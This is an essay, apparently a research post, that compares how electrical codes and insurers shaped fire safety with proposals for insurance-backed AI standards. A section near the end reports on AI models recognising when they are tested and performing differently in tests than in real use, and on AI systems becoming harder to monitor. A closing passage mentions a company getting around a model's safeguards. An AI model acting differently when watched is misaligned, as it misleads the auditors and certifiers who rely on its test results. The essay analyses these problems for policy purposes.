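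The judges followed the Washington court in distinguishing two purposes. According to LawNext's *Third Circuit Rules That UpCodes' Publication of Incorporated Building Standards Is Likely* (2026), they held that ASTM publishes standards to tell industry about current best practice, while UpCodes publishes them to tell people what the law is. The Copyright Alliance's *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol's Transformative Use Clarifications* objects that this confuses UpCodes' stated mission with how the text is actually used. That seems fair, since a builder may read the same page for the same reason on either site. The court's other reason, that nobody can publish the law without copying it, is stronger.

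ASTM replies that sales and licences pay for its work, and that if free copies destroy that income, nobody may update the standards. The judges took this seriously, but they had no figures for how much revenue came from standards that were also law. They also noted that ASTM had replaced nine of the ten standards with newer versions, which UpCodes did not publish.

The NFPA could be more vulnerable on this point. In states that already use the 2026 edition of the Code, the legally binding text is also the NFPA's newest product, so a free copy would compete directly with the book the NFPA is trying to sell.

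Standards bodies have asked Congress to pass the Pro Codes Act, which would let them keep their copyright in a standard that becomes law, provided they post it online where the public can read it for free. The bill fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed in a fast-track vote in the House of Representatives in 2024, and its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025. Free online access would have saved Leader Evaporator the trip to Boston, but the bill would not give other publishers the right to copy the text into a better database.

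### Packing a vote

The 1896 conference let manufacturers speak but not vote. By 1980 anyone who joined the NFPA could vote at its annual meeting, where a simple majority could overturn an expert panel's decision. That year one panel approved a proposal to allow plastic conduit in buildings, which threatened the companies that made steel conduit.

The US Supreme Court's opinion in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) describes how Allied Tube, the largest steel conduit maker, and its allies recruited 230 people to join the NFPA and vote against the proposal. The recruits included sales agents, employees from divisions that sold no electrical products and a sales director's wife. The steel companies spent over $100,000 on the effort. At the meeting, group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

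Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, appealed to the NFPA's board. The board found that the steel companies had got around the rules but had not broken them, and it let the vote stand. Indian Head then sued under antitrust law, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million, which the law tripled. The jury also found that Allied had acted at least partly because it sincerely believed plastic conduit was unsafe. This makes the case more troubling, because the safety argument and the commercial interest both counted against plastic conduit, and there was no way to tell them apart in the vote.

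Allied argued that companies are free to lobby for laws that hurt their competitors, and that state and local governments routinely turned the Code into law. The Supreme Court rejected this defence by seven votes to two, because the NFPA was not a legislature and many of the people voting had a financial stake in the result. The damages covered sales that Indian Head lost because the market followed the Code, but excluded those lost because governments adopted it. The ruling gave competitors a remedy for a packed vote, but left open what a city should do about a rule passed that way.

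The NFPA now lets people vote at its technical meeting only after 180 days of membership. That makes it harder to recruit voters at the last minute, but a company that plans further ahead could still recruit them.

### When the Code allows something dangerous

The Code can also be too permissive. Its 1968 edition allowed aluminium wire in household cable down to size 12, a thin wire used to feed outlets and switches. The building director of Huntington Beach, California, decided the available ways of connecting small aluminium wires were unsafe and banned the wires in houses and duplexes. An electrical contractor who wanted to use aluminium cable in a housing tract sued for a permit.

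The contractor had a reasonable argument. In 1970 California had told its cities to impose the same requirements as the national model codes, because uniform rules would make housing cheaper to build. If each city could ban what the Code allowed, builders would lose those savings.

In 1973, the California Court of Appeal upheld the ban in *Baum Electric Co. v. City of Huntington Beach*. The judges thought it unreasonable to suppose that the legislature wanted to put uniformity ahead of safety. They also found support in the Code, which described its provisions as a basic minimum and allowed only "approved" equipment, meaning equipment acceptable to the authority enforcing the Code. The term "approved", which had brought UL's judgement into local law, therefore also let a local official be stricter.

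The court did not decide whether aluminium wire was dangerous, because the contractor had agreed not to contest it. Later evidence supports the director. Several of the fire reports that Smith and McCoskrie analysed attributed poor connections to aluminium wiring. Aluminium expands and deforms differently from the metals in an outlet, so the joint can loosen and overheat. The Consumer Product Safety Commission now warns that homes wired with aluminium before 1972 are 55 times as likely as copper-wired homes to have an outlet connection reach "fire hazard conditions". That figure comes from a survey of overheating connections, so it does not mean 55 times as many fires.

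The director had also rejected "pigtailing", which means joining a short piece of copper wire to the end of the aluminium wire. The Commission advises against doing this with ordinary twist-on connectors, because they can overheat too.

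## What does this history suggest for voluntary AI standards?

Trout and colleagues argue that AI standards could develop the way electrical standards did. In their account, insurers took on a new hazard, a standards body set the tests, private associations drafted model codes, and governments adopted the codes once market use had shown that they worked. They want something similar for AI agents, systems built on large language models that plan and then act with little or no human oversight, for example by placing orders or moving money.

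Cristian Trout, the lead author, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that develops AIUC-1, one of the standards the plan compares. Three co-authors give the same affiliation. AIUC would gain if insurers took the plan's advice, a conflict of interest the authors disclose. Other authors come from insurers, universities and AI developers.

The last step in Trout and colleagues' account fits the history poorly. Pittsburgh enforced wiring rules before there was a national Code, and arc-fault breakers became mandatory before anyone knew how well they worked in homes. Going by that record, a government might adopt an AI standard mainly because it is finished and available. Trout and colleagues themselves warn that lawmakers could lock in a standard that has little to do with actual risk or that companies can easily game.

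### Four standards and an invented refund

In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honour it. Engineers call such false outputs hallucinations. Trout and colleagues compare how four standards deal with them:

| Standard | Publisher | What it asks for on hallucination | Certification | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 (2025) | AIUC | Specific safeguards and a pass in third-party tests | Yes | Quarterly |
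| AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Names the risk and recommends ways to measure and reduce it | No | Every few years |
| STAR for AI (2025) | Cloud Security Alliance | A general check for invalid outputs, with pointers to further guidance | Yes | Unknown |
| ISO 42001 (2023) | International Organization for Standardization | Does not mention it, but requires a documented process for checking the system | Yes | Probably every five years |

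(This ISO is unrelated to the insurance-data company that grades cities' fire protection.)

If an airline wanted to certify a similar chatbot under AIUC-1 today, an outside tester would have to run the chatbot through standard evaluations. AIUC-1 also prescribes safeguards such as a filter that checks answers against source material and citations that customers can see. ISO 42001 would require the airline to define and document how it verifies the system, but would not specifically require it to check for invented policies.

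ISO 42001 is a bit like the 1881 rule on wires passing through floors, which left the method open. AIUC-1 is more like the 1897 rule, which required a tube of porcelain or something similar. People already knew that porcelain doesn't burn, but Trout and colleagues compare only the published texts of the standards, so we can't tell from their work whether a chatbot certified under AIUC-1 would make up fewer refunds.

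### Do insurers have enough at stake?

Like the fire insurers of the 1880s, today's insurers already cover a new risk, mostly without intending to. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent coverage, meaning it came from policies that never mention AI. An insurer that doesn't know it covers a risk can't charge for it or attach conditions.

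Many insurers are withdrawing from AI coverage. In January 2026, forms from the Insurance Services Office took effect that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. W.R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance also filed their own exclusions, and US regulators have approved over 80 percent of such forms. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policy changes to build a robust AI insurance market.

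An insurer that has excluded AI has no reason to pay for an AI version of Merrill's laboratory. However, the Chicago insurers also considered refusing to insure the 1893 fair before they brought in Merrill. Insurers could change their minds about AI too if customers want their coverage back, as Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects. A few insurers already sell AI policies with limits of up to $50 million, though Trout and colleagues think the largest deployments will need ten to a hundred times as much.

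A bigger difference from the 1880s is that much AI coverage is liability insurance, which pays when the policyholder is legally responsible for harm to someone else. A fire insurer lost money when a building burned, whoever was to blame. A liability insurer can reduce its losses by preventing harm or by making it harder to prove. If nobody is liable, it has little reason to do either. The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) warn that insurance probably won't work without liability.

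American law on liability for harm caused by AI is unsettled. Eastland (2026) reported in October, in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, preferred existing liability law to new AI rules. But existing law has few precedents on whether the developer or the business using an agent must pay for damage the agent causes, or on how careful a developer has to be. On 9 October a federal task force told developers to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and remedy any harm. The European Union has dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

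### The lesson of cyber insurance

The general case for using insurers as private regulators is that insurers have better information and incentives than officials. The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation* argues that government regulators have no informational advantage on average and aren't paid for performance.

Sceptics answer that insurance also makes people less careful because someone else will pay for the damage, an effect economists call moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) accepts that insurance reduces harm only when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Trout cites the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz for the sceptics' examples of insurers that underpriced risk to win market share or encouraged box-ticking.

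Cyber insurance is probably the closest precedent for AI, and it is discouraging. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) describe more than two decades in which insurers largely failed to reduce their customers' risk. Companies rarely had to report attacks other than breaches of personal data, so insurers did not know how often attacks happened or what they cost. In 2019 and 2020 a surge in ransomware claims surprised them, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

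Insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. They relied on long questionnaires that didn't show how a company had set up its safeguards, and stricter checks might have driven customers to a competitor. They therefore based premiums mostly on a company's revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security saved little. Insurers also learned less from their own claims than they could have, because the lawyers they supplied after an attack sometimes didn't want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place.

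Schwarcz and Wolff expect many AI risks to be harder still. A victim may never learn that an attacker used AI, and experts agree on few safeguards beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing.

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that every new risk starts without loss data, and that testers can cheaply attack a live AI system to see how it fails, unlike a nuclear plant. Cyber insurers have also improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed to require certain controls, such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). Trout thinks even crude premiums would help because they would rise with the amount of AI a company deploys.

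The electrical history supports Trout's argument about missing loss data. Insurers could write their first wiring rules with almost no record of losses because engineers could explain how an overloaded wire starts a fire. Engineers can seldom explain an AI system's failures so precisely, which makes the precedent less reassuring for AI safeguards. Trout also points out that cyber insurance is profitable, but an insurer can profit from covering breaches without preventing any.

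Both sides support one remedy, California's SB 53, which requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff praise the law, and Trout calls it a step in the right direction.

### Would a mutual work better?

In the 2025 article, Trout finds that insurers have much less potential to reduce harm from product accidents and small risks, because market pressure already gives companies a reason to avoid them. A chatbot's invented refund seems to be both a product accident and a small risk. By this reasoning, insurers are unlikely to repeat UL's success with everyday chatbot errors, even though standards such as AIUC-1 cover these errors in detail. Trout sees more potential for insurers to reduce harm from rare catastrophes, which companies tend to neglect.

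One proposal is for AI companies to own their insurer, as the New England mills owned the factory mutuals. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), which Dattani wrote with Trout and Rune Kvist of AIUC, suggests that a mutual of frontier AI companies could enforce standards, review incidents and pool money for safety research.

Trout's preferred model is nuclear power, where a mutual insurer covers some of the risks. In the 1970s nuclear insurers put the frequency of serious incidents at about one in 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be the right order of magnitude. The estimate in a government report of the time was one in 20,000. The insurers' estimate is decent evidence that they can price a catastrophe with very little data, at least for a technology that changes slowly.

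An AI mutual would have far fewer members than the factory mutuals had mills, and its members would vote on their own rules, which manufacturers could not do in 1896. Trout answers that no single member would control the mutual's board. That helps with rivalry between members, but not with a safeguard they all find expensive. The 2025 article also expresses doubt that such an insurer would form without a law requiring AI companies to carry catastrophe coverage. If that's right, setting voluntary standards this way would first require mandatory insurance.

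### Products that notice the test

Unlike the arc-fault breakers that UL tests, AI models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses the company's figures for its model Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of transcripts from automated behavioural audits, readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three other recent models. According to cheema, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this made the model look safer or less safe.

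Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied at OpenAI had lower success rates in safety tests than in comparable real use. This is the opposite of the worry that models behave better when they notice a test, which would make a certificate overstate their safety. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference to its scores. Telling it what the test was measuring changed them substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction when it was false.

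So a poor score may partly reflect a model's wrong guess about the test. A good score could also reflect a guess, because a published test with a familiar format might reveal what it measures. Testers could keep the details secret, but if a law required companies to pass the test, they would have to obey a rule they could not read.

Checking the system in use would avoid some of this, but that may be getting harder too. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

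An agent can also change after it passes, for example when its developer updates the underlying model. Alfred Stone, the architects' delegate, had the same worry about approved wire in 1896. Under AIUC-1, tests are repeated every quarter. UL Solutions, UL's commercial testing company, also works on products that contain AI. In Slone (2026, *Scaling Laws*), its chief scientist joins a discussion of why evaluation must be repeated.

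### Putting a quarterly standard into law

According to Trout and colleagues, an AI standard must either change as fast as the technology or stay so abstract that it gives little guidance. Revising a standard every quarter works well for an insurer, which can name the new version when a policy comes up for renewal, but poorly for legislatures. After the rulings in Kansas, Oregon and California, a state would be safer naming one dated version.

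If a state took about a year to adopt AIUC-1, as Minnesota did with the 2026 Code, the version it adopted would be about four revisions old on its first day. Trout and colleagues say the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, agents would by then be handling tasks eight times as long as when the version came out. An old AI standard might not cover the main danger, whereas an old edition of the Code is still mostly sound because copper still heats up the same way.

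A standard can influence the law even if no government adopts it. In a negligence case, an American court asks roughly whether a further precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. A respected standard helps judges and juries decide what a careful company would have done, although Trout and colleagues think certification will almost never settle a case by itself. They expect courts to prefer NIST's framework to ISO 42001, as courts already do with NIST's cybersecurity framework, apparently because it is free and comes from a US government body. If so, NIST's framework would be the most influential text, even though it offers no certification and sets no pass mark.

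Legislatures could go further and give certified companies a legal defence. Under some proposals, the government would license private verifiers instead of choosing a standard itself. Each verifier would write its own standard and audit products that companies submitted voluntarily. A company that passed would be presumed to have met its duty of care. The government could revoke a verifier's licence. This arrangement resembles OSHA's system of recognising laboratories, and the verifiers could update their standards without waiting for a new law.

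The plan also resembles Culver City's clause on UL listings, which a California court struck down. Someone would surely challenge the plan too, but it would probably stand a better chance in court. A revocable licence gives the government more control than Culver City had over UL, and the presumption would matter in civil suits, not in criminal cases like those the judges had in mind.

### Who could refuse?

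AI auditors usually have much less power than Torrance's city electrician, who could keep a building's electricity off. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's safety claims for METR, an independent evaluator. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, much like an electrician judging a house from the owner's description of the wiring. Anthropic could also veto publication, though it asked for no redactions and METR kept its conclusions. METR expects different terms in future.

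The quality of auditors is another problem. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 500 AI assurance firms in the UK, few if any of them certified by the national accreditation service.

Insurers can refuse coverage, or refuse a claim if the customer's certification has lapsed, but this works only on companies that want outside insurance. Cut-price wiremen escaped this pressure in 1896, and some of the richest companies in the world could escape it with AI. Trout notes that Google and Microsoft already insure themselves through their own subsidiaries.

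The US government has shown that it can cut off a model. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues for mandatory vetting and criticizes the voluntary arrangements because AI companies can leave them whenever they like. But it also describes an export-control directive of 12 June 2026 that in effect suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. The directive came after another company found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials, though no systematic evaluation had found Fable riskier than other models. Even without a written code, Pasadena's electrician had to put the defects in writing, and the owner could appeal.

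Torrance also enforced its rules through the power company. The nearest equivalent for AI agents is probably the provider of the underlying model, since three providers account for over 80 percent of deployments. Trout and colleagues want these providers to share usage data with insurers. A law could go further and forbid them to supply models to agents that had failed an inspection. This would cover businesses without insurance but not the providers' own models, and inspectors would still need a standard to apply.
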